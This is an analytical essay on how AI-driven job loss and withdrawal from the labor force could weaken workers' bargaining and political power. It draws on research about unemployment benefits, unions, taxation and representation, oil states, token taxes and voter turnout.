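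The end of 2026 suggests that leaving the labor force does not generally make workers scarce and well paid. Unemployment had fallen from 4.5% to 4.0% in a year, and the labor force had shrunk by 1 million according to the published figures Rainey reported, or grown only slightly after correcting for new population estimates. Yet hourly earnings rose by only 3.0% over the year to November, the slowest pace since May 2021, according to an economist interviewed for *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). In *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, Garcia and Glasner (2026) argue that long periods of tight labor markets matter a great deal for broad wage growth, and they count a labor market as tight when unemployment is 5% or less. This measure works when low unemployment means that employers are competing for workers, but unemployment can also be low because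 people have stopped looking for work.

Some evidence points the other way. Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, sees signs that wage growth is picking up again, especially for low-wage workers. CBS News' *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years* (2026) reports that people who changed jobs in July 2026 got average raises of 12.5%, the most in three years, and that most of those with larger raises were lower-paid hourly workers. The Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) shows a much smaller advantage for August, with wage growth of 5.0% for job changers and 3.6% for everyone else. Both sources suggest that changing employers is still the best way for a worker to get a raise.

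Part of the labor force's weakness in 2026 comes from low immigration, which Baker puts near zero on net. Low immigration creates less of a worker shortage than retirement does. Retirees stop working but keep buying groceries and seeing doctors, so employers still need workers to provide those goods and services. An immigrant who never arrives doesn't work or spend money in the United States, so low immigration reduces demand for labor as well as supply.

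### Benefits and the power to refuse

Many supporters of income support hope that it will let workers turn down bad jobs and so force employers to improve them. The bargaining formula seems to support this, because benefits for people without jobs raise workers' outside option. Four reforms in Austria, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, raised unemployment benefits for workers in some pay ranges but not others. The 1985 reform raised some workers' benefits by as much as 28%. Jäger and colleagues used these reforms to test the idea, comparing the later wage growth of employed people whose potential benefits had risen with that of similar people whose benefits had not.

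Austria is a good place to look for an effect because workers who quit there can claim benefits after 28 days. In the United States, people who quit usually can't claim at all, so an Austrian worker's threat to quit should be more credible.

To predict the effect, let τ be the share of time after leaving a job that a worker expects to spend on benefits, about 10% in Austria. An extra dollar of benefits raises the outside option by τ dollars directly. It also raises pay in the worker's next job, because the worker will bargain there from a stronger position too, and that improves the outside option today. Adding up both effects gives

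wage increase per extra $1 of benefits = (1 − φ)τ ÷ [1 − (1 − φ)(1 − τ)].

With φ = 0.1 and τ = 0.104, the prediction is 0.0936 ÷ 0.1936, or about $0.48. Allowing for time spent out of work without benefits lowers it to $0.24.

For a $100 increase in monthly benefits, the formula predicts a raise of $24 to $48 a month. Workers actually got less than $1, and the main estimates rule out anything above $3. Raises were no larger for low-paid workers, those likely to face long unemployment, or people hired straight out of unemployment, for whom employers had to set a new wage. Surveys suggest that Austrians know what benefits they would get, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

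Jäger and colleagues think wages may respond to competing job offers instead. Workers who want higher pay can believably threaten to join a competitor, but mostly can't believably threaten to go on unemployment benefits. Competing offers can't be the full explanation, because people hired out of unemployment usually have none, and benefits barely affected their pay either. Another possibility is that neither side seriously threatens to walk away, only to drag out the negotiation.

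These results suggest that income support adds little to workers' bargaining power. A universal basic income should do even less than unemployment benefits through this route, because people receive it whether or not they work, so they give up just as much income by refusing a job offer as they would without it. It could still help someone with no savings hold out for a better offer.

The Austrian study compares workers in the same labor market, so it can't detect a rise in everyone's pay. If generous benefits led many people to stop working, employers might have to pay all the remaining workers more, including those whose own benefits had not changed. But this scarcity argument depends on employers wanting to replace the people who left. Benefits would protect displaced workers from poverty even if they did not raise wages.

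### Strikes and unions

Workers also bargain together. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguished structural power, which workers have because of their position in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by organizing in unions, works councils and parties. Structural power can come from a tight labor market or from holding a job that much other work depends on. For example, a few dozen crane operators can close a port by striking, while a strike by a few hundred of its office staff might take a week to delay a ship.

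People outside the labor force can't strike because they have no work to withhold. How their absence affects workers who are still employed depends on why they left. If they left by choice, employers will struggle to replace strikers. If AI took over their jobs, it may be able to take over the strikers' jobs as well. Even then, people who have stopped looking for work are less likely than unemployed people to cross a picket line for a job.

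Automation can also give a few workers more structural power even as workers as a whole lose leverage. Suppose robots replace 400 warehouse pickers and the company keeps 20 technicians to run the robots. Those 20 could stop the whole warehouse, so they could probably negotiate very good pay. But they would be bargaining only for themselves, and the 400 would gain only if the technicians chose to strike on their behalf.

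Unions suffer more directly, because most people belong to a union through their job. The union membership rate, the usual statistic, can fail to show this, much as the unemployment rate can fail to show job loss. For example, an industry might have 1,000 workers, of whom 200 are union members paying $50 a month. If half of the members and half of the non-members lose their jobs, the membership rate is still 20%, but the union's monthly income falls from $10,000 to $5,000, and it has half as many people to picket.

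Leaving the labor force explains little of the decline in American unions. Union membership fell from about 20% of employees in 1983 to about 10% in 2024. These figures count only people with jobs, so they show that workers can lose much of the power they get from organizing even if they never leave work.

### Lost power or new technology

Some economists think this loss of power is the main reason for decades of weak wage growth. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) estimated that the extra pay American workers received by sharing in their employers' profits fell from about 12% of the income generated by nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s. They blame weaker unions, shareholders who pushed managers to cut labor costs, and a lower real minimum wage. In the bargaining formula, this decline is a fall in workers' share of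 the surplus (φ). Weaker bargaining power would also explain why unemployment fell so low in the late 2010s without setting off inflation.

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) apply this view to AI in an EPI report, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. They point out that wages grew strongly during the fast technological change of the late 1990s because unemployment was low. If technology were the main problem, they argue, its effects should have grown as computers spread. But the mix of occupations changed about half as fast after 2000 as it did between 1940 and 1980. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex, college graduates' earnings advantage over other workers rose from about 35% in 1979 to 63% in 2000, but only to 67% by 2023.

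The report also compares countries that had access to the same technology. Between 2000 and 2022, the employment rate of people aged 25 to 64 who had finished high school but not college fell from 77% to 71% in the United States and rose from 70% to 83% in Germany. This suggests that institutions matter a lot, although German industry also gained from exports to China and Eastern Europe in a way American industry did not.

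The best-known recent case for technology is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in relative pay among groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016 to automation, mostly because it took over routine tasks that some groups had specialized in. A flat college premium doesn't disprove this, since automation can lower the pay of some workers within each education group. The two sides are also partly explaining different things, since Acemoglu and Restrepo study why some groups of workers fell behind others, while Stansbury and Summers study how companies divide income between workers and owners.

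Technology can also weaken workers without replacing any of them. An employer can get people to work hard by paying them so well that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Cheaper monitoring makes good pay less necessary. EPI gives the example of electronic recorders in long-haul trucks, which companies first installed to check that drivers rested and later used to avoid paying for time when the truck wasn't moving. The same recorders could prove that drivers had spent hours waiting, unpaid, to load at a port. Bivens and Zipperer think the strong truckers' union of the 1950s would have stopped companies from using the recorders against drivers.

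Their preferred remedies are stronger unions, better social insurance and enough government spending to keep unemployment low. Such spending worked quickly after the pandemic, when unemployment fell from 6.7% in December 2020 to below 4% a year later. But it works only if it leads employers to hire people. If AI could supply most of what customers wanted at lower cost, the same spending would create fewer jobs.

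Unions face a similar limit. Truckers with a strong union can bargain over a device that records their driving, because the company still needs drivers. Once trucks can drive themselves, the union can keep bargaining as long as some routes need a human driver. After that, it would need the government to restrict driverless trucks or to make companies share what they save.

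## What governments need from workers: taxes, production and consent

Workers who lose leverage over employers come to depend more on politics. Whether governments would protect them depends on why governments respond to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments do so largely because they need people, and that AI could end that need.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people influence governments and markets. People act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because states have always needed citizens to do the work, pay the taxes, and staff the offices and the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and they credit it with much of what states have done for ordinary people, including mass schooling. If AI systems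 could do the same jobs, a government could neglect its citizens without much harm to itself. This could happen without anyone planning it, if each ministry and company simply kept choosing the cheaper option.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose households receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces today, and 90 of 1,000 units once AI does most of the work. They are 50% richer, but their share has dropped from 60% to 9%, and most of the economy now produces for someone or something else. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI systems to write and apply the laws and would lose little by ignoring voters. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

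Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put the same idea in terms of investment. A state builds schools and roads partly because educated people who can get to work pay more tax, and a software company offers free meals because its engineers could leave. They argue that once AI brings in the money instead of workers, spending on people no longer pays for itself.

In an older version of the argument, factory owners had less to fear from democracy than landowners did, because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate and because they wanted educated workers anyway. Refusing democracy was also riskier for them, since strikers, city crowds and conscripts could all hurt them. Full automation would make strikers and conscripts irrelevant. It would also give elites more reason to oppose democracy, since many voters would live on benefits and might demand much more redistribution.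 The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* also argued that automation threatens democracy, because democracy is unlikely to survive the loss of the middle class.

These arguments depend on labor losing its value, which can happen without anyone leaving the labor force. If AI could do every job for a tenth of today's pay and people accepted that pay, participation would not change, but hardly anyone would need human workers. Labor's share of national income is therefore a better gauge of this danger than the participation rate. Kulveit and colleagues say that share has been around 60% in the United States for over a century, although some measures show a decline since about 2000.

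Leaving the labor force does reduce some kinds of influence. People with no job or earnings pay no payroll tax and can't strike, though they can still join a riot.

### Taxpayers who can withhold

In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) argue formally that a government short of revenue may give taxpayers influence over its policies so that they pay more willingly. They argue that taxpayers get better terms when they can more easily move their assets out of the government's reach. They were thinking of the rise of parliaments in Western Europe.

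Suppose a king is fighting a war that disrupts trade. A merchant with an income of 100 will pay 10 in tax, and will hide his goods or ship them abroad if the king asks for more. If the king makes peace, the merchant will pay 25. Peace would therefore bring in 15 more in tax, so the king makes peace unless the war is worth more than that to him. A landowner with the same income can't move his fields. The king collects 25 from him in war or peace, and so has no reason to consult him about the war.

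So paying a lot of tax brings influence only if the taxpayer can withhold it. Most workers are more like the landowner than the merchant, because few can move abroad and their employers deduct the tax before paying them. Working less is one of the few ways they can withhold tax, and it gives them leverage only while their work is worth taxing.

Boucoyannis (2014), in *Taxation of the Rich and the Origins of Constitutionalism*, re-examines medieval England and France and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. She argues that representative institutions took hold where the ruler was strong enough to tax the most powerful people, who then had a reason to make their dealings with the ruler regular. The two accounts disagree about whether parliaments came from a ruler's weakness or strength, and neither is about workers, since medieval parliaments represented mainly landowners, clergy and merchants.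 Although both accounts are good evidence that taxpayers can win a say in government, they do little to show that ordinary people got the vote because they paid taxes.

### What a smaller labor force would cost the Treasury

The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. About half came from individual income taxes, about a third from payroll taxes, and about 9% from the corporate income tax. Individual income taxes fall on dividends, capital gains and business profits as well as pay. If two-thirds of individual income tax revenue comes from pay, which is a rough assumption, taxes on work bring in about 67% of federal revenue.

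Now suppose the participation rate falls from 62% to 54%, the AI experts' median forecast for 2050 if AI advances rapidly. For a given adult population, the labor force shrinks to 54/62 = 87.1% of its former size, a fall of about 13%. If the people who leave had been paying an average amount of tax, and the unemployment rate doesn't change, the loss is

0.129 × 67% ≈ 8.6% of federal revenue,

or about $450 billion a year at 2025 levels.

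That is probably too high, because low-paid workers are more likely to leave. Income tax rates rise with income, so if the leavers had earned half the average, they would have paid less than half the average tax, and the loss would be below 4.3%. But the calculation leaves out state taxes and any extra spending on benefits. Part of the fall to 54% would come from aging, which would strain the budget even without AI.

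The Treasury could lose more revenue from pay cuts than from people leaving the labor force. If everyone's pay fell by 13% but nobody left the labor force, income tax revenue would fall by more than 13%, because a larger share of people's pay would be taxed at low rates or not at all. A government that tracked only the participation rate would miss this loss.

Congress could replace the $450 billion by roughly doubling the corporate income tax. That tax would then supply about 17% of federal revenue, while taxes on work would still supply about 58%. Drago and Laine suggest watching for national budgets that start to resemble those of resource exporters. By their figures, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By that test, the US government would still depend mainly on people who work,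 even after a historically extraordinary fall in labor force participation.

A collapse in the value of labor would be another matter. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work could raise:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)],

where α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work as taxes take more of their pay. Take ε = 0.5. If labor receives 60% of income, the maximum is 0.6/1.3, or 46% of GDP. If it receives 10%, the maximum is 9.5%. American taxes at all levels of government come to roughly a quarter of GDP. Taxes on work alone could no longer raise that much once labor's share dropped below about 29%, or in practice well before then, because the formula assumes tax rates that no electorate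 would accept (77% in the first case).

If capital paid the taxes instead of workers, Bates and Lien's model implies that governments would listen more to the owners of capital that could move. A data center is hard to move once it is built, but its owner's profits are not, and Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already shift ownership of software and other intangible assets to low-tax countries. A government that lived on AI companies' taxes might therefore bargain with them over regulation, energy and immigration, much as the king bargained with the merchant. Silve, in *Democratic spillovers*, argues that democratization happened only where representative bodies spoke for the owners of the more mobile asset. If so, parliaments could survive the change while serving fewer people. Boucoyannis's account is more hopeful, because a state that can force its richest companies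 to pay gives them a reason to want working courts and legislatures, which other people can use too.

### The power to stop production

Workers can also threaten the economy on which tax revenue depends. The sociologist Adaner Usmani makes this argument in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), a Marxist Sociology Blog post summarizing his 2018 academic article. Any government needs investment to keep the economy healthy, so it defers to investors even if none of them holds office. A rich person can withhold an investment alone, while a worker has only their labor to withhold and has to persuade others to stop work too. That is much harder, so the rich always start with an advantage.

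The size of that advantage depends on how much power people's jobs give them to disrupt the economy, and on whether they share large workplaces where organizing is easy. Usmani measured this disruptive power as the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, the traditional strongholds of the labor movement. In data on dozens of countries over much of the modern period, he found that countries became more democratic as this share grew, other things being equal. A strong landlord class held democracy back, partly because landlords often used coercion to keep their workers.

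The measure's denominator includes all working-age people, so it falls by the same amount whether a miner leaves the labor force or takes a job in a shop. On Usmani's view, then, workers can lose political power by changing occupations, even if labor force participation and pay stay the same.

Part of this has already happened in rich countries. American manufacturing employment fell steeply during the China shock, and the United States went on holding competitive elections. One possible reason is that people need less power to disrupt to keep democracy than to win it. Another is that the four industries are a dated measure of that power, because a strike by nurses, air traffic controllers or the engineers who run payment systems would also do a lot of damage. Usmani himself thinks that a decline in ordinary people's capacity to disrupt has caused some of democracy's present troubles. His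 result is a correlation across countries that were changing in many ways at once. He also found links with education and democratic neighbors, and industrial jobs tend to arrive along with cities, newspapers and mass armies.

AI would weaken this kind of power even if it took over only part of an industry's work, as long as it could keep essential services running during a strike. In a rail strike, for example, a few automated lines might move enough freight for the government to wait it out.

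### The threat of revolt

People who have no jobs, and so cannot strike, can still protest or revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain nineteenth-century voting reforms by this threat. They ask why an elite afraid of revolution would give up power permanently when it could simply hand out money.

In a hypothetical country, 80% of people have an income of $50 a year and the richest 20% have $300, so the average is $100. If the country were a democracy, the poor majority would set a tax of 40%, the most it could charge before people moved their income out of the tax collector's reach, and share the proceeds equally. A poor person would then have 0.6 × $50 + $40 = $70. A revolution would destroy half the economy and split the rest among the poor, giving each of them $50/0.8 = $62.50. The poor would do best under democracy, but they would still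 prefer a revolution to their current $50.

Revolution is possible only in some years, such as when the poor are organized or the army is away. In such a year the elite can offer to pay out $70 each and stay in power, but everyone knows that it will stop paying when the danger has passed. Let *q* be the chance that any later year is dangerous, and suppose the current year counts for a tenth of what a poor person cares about and the future for nine-tenths. The offer is then worth

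0.1 × $70 + 0.9 × ($50 + $20*q*) = $52 + $18*q*

a year. It beats revolution only if *q* is above 0.58. If danger comes in three years out of ten, the offer is worth $57.40 and the poor revolt unless they get the vote, which guarantees payments in quiet years as well. If it comes in seven years out of ten, the offer is worth $64.60 and the elite can keep power by paying. A constant threat therefore produces welfare spending and an occasional one produces votes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state.

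The British record fits reasonably well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, rulers in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands made reforms, having seen what might happen to them. But it notes that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

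Who takes part seems to matter a great deal. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, recorded which social group dominated each major mass movement against a government between 1900 and 2006, in about 150 countries. Democracy followed most often when industrial workers led the movement, and this held up when they allowed for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed, and peasant movements rarely led to democracy. Dahlum and colleagues credit workers' unions, international labor networks and political parties, which let them coordinate a serious challenge. They contrast Tunisia, where organized labor joined a broad coalition during the Arab Spring, with Egypt, where urban professionals dominated. (Tunisia's democracy lasted only until 2021, when the president suspended parliament.)

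Workers may also be more willing to organize where a regime is already weak, which would make their effect look larger than it is. Still, the finding is bad news for people outside the labor force, who are numerous, as peasants were, but might lack organization for similar reasons.

In one respect, though, joblessness makes revolt more likely. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the threat of revolution is greatest when people give up little by taking part, as in a recession. People without jobs don't risk losing one by joining a revolt. Mass withdrawal from work could therefore make a government try harder to please people, at least while it needs human police and soldiers to control them.

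AI could change this part of the argument most. Police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and because a government recruits them from the population, it can't mistreat that population too badly. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken both restraints. In the model, this is the same as making revolution hopeless in every year, which leaves an elite in power with no reason to offer either votes or money. This doesn't depend on people leaving the labor force, since a fully employed population facing an automated army would be in the same position.

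The model is less useful for countries where everyone can already vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that an elite can't take the vote back, and they leave coups to other work. But people worried about AI want to know whether an elite could take the vote back without needing anyone's cooperation.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews these theories and doubts that elites' fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with many armed civilians are not noticeably more democratic. That is a poor test, since strikes and unarmed crowds can also frighten a government. He gives more weight to foreign wars, because rulers needed large armies and the taxes to pay for them, and most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. If he is right, automating the military would harm democracy more than automating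 office work.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their people's work, such as oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine, and Irwin and colleagues all use them as a preview of an AI economy. If the analogy holds, oil revenue should make governments less accountable.

At first sight, oil seems to hinder democracy. Among 113 states between 1971 and 1997, those that depended more on oil exports were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Other minerals showed the same pattern, but non-mineral commodities did not. Three explanations have at least limited support: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for larger security forces, and growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that usually accompany growth.

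Comparing countries in this way can mislead. Saudi Arabia has far more oil than Denmark and, unlike Denmark, doesn't elect its national government, but it was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore followed each country over a long period to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no link between reliance on resources and whether democracies broke down or dictatorships became more democratic.

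In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyzed the same data, which begin in 1800, but split the period. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980, an effect that pooling all the years hides. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until governments in developing countries captured them after the upheavals of the 1970s.

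This exchange suggests that a valuable resource does little political harm until the money from it reaches the government. AI profits go first to private companies, which for most countries are foreign, so many governments would be closer to an oil state of 1950 than to one of 1990. They would lose tax revenue from workers without gaining much from AI, and would still need whatever their citizens could pay. The rentier problem would be greatest in countries that own the AI companies, or that host them and tax them heavily.

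Even after 1980, oil doesn't determine how a government treats people. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's case of frequent danger. Omanis got hospitals without getting a vote, so a government can respond to what people need while ignoring much of what they want. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbors on average.

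Norway is the usual counterexample. It became independent in 1905 and was a stable democracy, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press, for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

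It matters whether democratic institutions exist before the money arrives. A dictator who strikes oil can spend the revenue on his guards before any opposition party exists. A prime minister who tried this in an established democracy would face judges, auditors, journalists and a rival party promising to spend the money on voters. Rich democracies would already have these defenses when AI revenue arrived, so Norway is a better guide for them than Equatorial Guinea.

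But Norway doesn't test the strongest version of the claim, because its government still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and the country needs teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors as much as any other. No oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether. Drago and Laine add that oil, unlike AI, runs out, which gives even autocrats a reason to invest in other industries and in the people to work in them.

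### Replies to the hypothesis

Critics mostly doubt that democracy depends so heavily on governments needing workers, though few deny that this need gives people some influence. The conditions that created democracy need not be the ones that sustain it. Politicians in a democracy also need votes to keep their jobs, wherever the state's money comes from.

Von Knebel takes the point about origins seriously and looks separately at why democracies last. He cites an estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20%, and research suggesting that democracies tend to win the wars they fight and correct mistakes faster. These advantages would give leaders reasons other than fear to keep democracy. But he expects AI to erode them, because it could help autocrats gather accurate information and act on it, which is what they have been worst at.

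Growth is a second reason for doubt. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to increase inequality and social tension in advanced democracies, but thinks that higher output and capable governments may offset much of this. In the invented economy that grows from 100 units to 1,000, giving every household what it has today would cost 6% of output. An elite might pay that out of mild goodwill, or to avoid trouble. Drago and Laine argue, however, that a country that taxes AI to support its people could fall behind competitors that don't. Still, a large country could probably bear a 6% cost, and voters in open economies have kept much more expensive welfare states going for decades. Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this, since relative disempowerment is compatible with generous support. They worry that nobody would be in a position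 to insist on that support.

Any estimate of how likely this is remains guesswork. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how human-level AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, and calls this a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but very bad. Kulveit and colleagues write as if the pressure toward disempowerment were the default. They give no estimate of how far labor's value would have to fall before governments changed their behavior, and the oil evidence suggests that in established democracies it might have to fall a long way.

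### Taxing AI or sharing its ownership

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that companies count to bill for the use of language models. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to a customer's bill for $1 of tokens. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, which would help countries that host no AI companies and make it harder to avoid the tax by moving profits abroad. In Bates and Lien's terms, the tax falls on something that can't easily leave the country, so the government has less need to win the companies' goodwill.

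Companies could underreport their tokens, because only they see everything a model generates. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that cloud computing providers count the tokens. If outside checks failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside. This method wouldn't cover people who run a model on their own machines, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also acknowledge that the tax might discourage innovation, and that the countries with the leading AI companies might block it.

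A more serious problem is that they would tax only final consumption and exempt purchases between businesses, so as not to distort investment. An insurer that replaced 500 claims processors with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it bought, while a student using a chatbot for an essay would be taxed. The tax might raise money, but it would do little to correct what Irwin and colleagues see as AI's unfair advantage over human workers, whose pay is taxed more heavily than capital.

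The tax would also need a very large base. At a rate of 10%, replacing the $450 billion from the participation example would require Americans to spend $4.5 trillion a year on taxable AI services, about a seventh of GDP in 2025. Exempting businesses makes that total harder to reach.

A token tax wouldn't restore people's leverage either. If a government pays a man $1,000 a month and gets $20 back when he uses a chatbot, it doesn't depend on him for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues object more broadly that all state redistribution makes up for lost economic influence by relying on the state's goodwill, and gives the state economic leverage over the people it supports. Irwin and colleagues' answer is to pass the tax early, while governments still have reasons to care.

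Spreading the ownership of AI companies is meant to avoid that dependence. If every adult owned shares, part of their income would come from dividends, which don't need a yearly budget vote. Ownership could also give them leverage, because Bates and Lien expect governments to listen to owners of mobile capital. A state fund like Norway's is easier to set up. If Norway's fund paid out 3% a year, it could provide about $9,000 per person. But the state owns the fund, so citizens control it only through their votes and gain no separate leverage.

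People who need cash sell their individual shares early and cheaply, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop shareholders from threatening to take their money elsewhere. Usmani's point about collective action also applies here. A billionaire can move an investment alone, but 200 million small shareholders would have to act together, much like workers organizing a strike. Shares are also worth something only as long as courts enforce their owners' rights.

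Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful. They want more democratic institutions, but they don't think institutions alone would last, so they also want technology that spreads AI's power widely and works with human skills. They concede that giving everyone powerful AI also gives it to people who would do harm with it, which creates pressure to centralize control again. Their plan also depends on how well people working with AI can compete with AI alone. Companies will hire a person without being told to if that person, working with AI, does the job better than AI would alone. But if AI alone does it better and more cheaply, someone has to keep paying the extra cost of employing a person.

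## Political influence without a job: voters, retirees and benefit recipients

More than 100 million Americans are already outside the labor force, and most of them can vote. If governments mainly served people whose work they needed, those outside the labor force should already be getting less than workers do. Some have lost much of their support, including single mothers on welfare in the 1990s. But retirees, the largest group, have defended their benefits better than almost anyone.

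### Who votes

In the 1996 election, 59.2% of employed citizens and 41.5% of unemployed citizens voted, according to the Census Bureau. Its totals imply that turnout among people outside the labor force was 58.3%, almost the same as among workers, largely because many of them were retirees. About half of the people outside the labor force were 65 or over. If roughly 68% of them voted, as older citizens in general did, turnout among those under 65 was around 50%, about midway between the rates for the employed and the unemployed. However, this younger group included students and parents at home as well as people who had given up on work.

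The pattern was similar in 2024. Turnout was 74.7% among people aged 65 and over, 65.7% among private-sector employees and just over half among the unemployed, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?* (2025).

These figures rely on people's own reports, and some people say they voted when they didn't. McCarthy, Tanigawa-Lau and colleagues checked the answers of 29,431 adults against state voting records (*Vote-By-Mail Regimes and the Disability Turnout Gap*, 2026). Among people whose health prevented them from working, 63.9% said they had voted in 2024, but only 54.2% had. Turnout was 63% among people with none of the six disabilities that government surveys ask about. Among people who received disability income, 59.3% voted, so living on a benefit doesn't necessarily mean withdrawing from politics.

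Even if not working caused the whole nine-point gap, the loss of votes would be small. If 11 million people left the labor force, the number that economists in Karger and colleagues' study attributed to rapid AI progress by 2050, they would cast about a million fewer votes. That is 0.6% of the 154 million votes reported in the Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). Displaced workers would still cast most of the votes they cast now, but it is less certain that politicians would compete for them.

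### When people lose their jobs

The political scientist Steven Rosenstone found in 1982 that people who had lost their jobs shortly before the 1974 election were less likely to vote than similar people with jobs. Those who had been out of work for a long time were about as likely to vote as the employed. He thought people who had just lost a job were too busy with urgent problems to think about politics.

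Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2018), in *Beyond Opportunity Costs*, repeated the analysis for twenty national elections from 1974 to 2014. Job loss was associated with significantly lower turnout in eighteen of them. The initial drop was 7.6 percentage points in 1982, when unemployment was very high, and a similar 7.0 points in 2000, when it was very low. But in 1982 people who had been unemployed for 11 to 14 weeks were 3.8 points more likely to vote than those in their first month, compared with 1.1 points in 2000. With three exceptions, this recovery appeared only in elections when the unemployment rate was above 5.7%.

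Rosenstone's explanation doesn't account for this difference, since people who have been out of work for three months have as much free time when unemployment is low as when it is high. Aytaç and colleagues think that when unemployment is high, challengers campaign by blaming the government for it, and people who had been blaming themselves get angry and vote. In an experiment in October 2016, they showed some unemployed Americans a sympathetic story about a jobless woman. The story made readers feel less guilty but didn't raise their stated likelihood of voting. Adding a passage that blamed politicians raised it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and by half a point among those who hadn't voted in 2012.

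Labor-force exit could weaken this response because it keeps the unemployment rate low, which gives challengers less reason to campaign on lost jobs. But politicians can also blame AI companies directly, and voters may believe them even when the official unemployment rate is low. Aytaç and colleagues studied only people in the labor force, so we can't tell from their results how people who have stopped looking for work would respond.

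Burden and Wichowsky (2014), in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, found that turnout was higher in American counties when unemployment was higher. This can happen even if unemployed people themselves vote less. Suppose 50 of a county's 1,000 voters lose their jobs and their turnout falls by eight percentage points, which means four fewer votes. If worry raises turnout among the other 950 by one point, they cast nine or ten more. Much of the political effect of job losses may therefore come from people who still have jobs and fear losing them.

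People who lose jobs differ from those who keep them, so some of the lower turnout may have other causes. Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote?* (2012) describes a better comparison, between people who lost jobs in the four weeks before Election Day and people who lost them in the four weeks after. Job loss lowered turnout in states with low unemployment and raised it in states with high unemployment. In a thesis written at Norway's Frisch Centre for Economic Research, Grøtting concluded that unemployment was not the main reason so many unemployed people abstain, although recent unemployment did affect turnout among the young. According to the University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study*, the sociologist Leo Azzollini found that past unemployment reduced later turnout, especially among people who had felt stigmatized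 by it.

### What people learn at work

People need more skill and confidence to lobby an official or run a campaign than to vote. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Verba, Schlozman and Brady explained political activity by three things: resources such as money and skills, interest in politics, and being asked to take part. Jobs can supply all three. Their survey asked whether, at work, people had written a letter, helped make a decision at a meeting, chaired a meeting or given a presentation. Someone who does these things for an employer can also do them for a tenants' association.

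Better-paid jobs offer far more of this practice. A marketing manager who loses her job to AI also loses weekly meetings and presentations, which a warehouse picker may never have had. But the manager already has the skills, so young people who never get an office job may lose more. Churches and clubs teach the same skills, and people can join them without a job.

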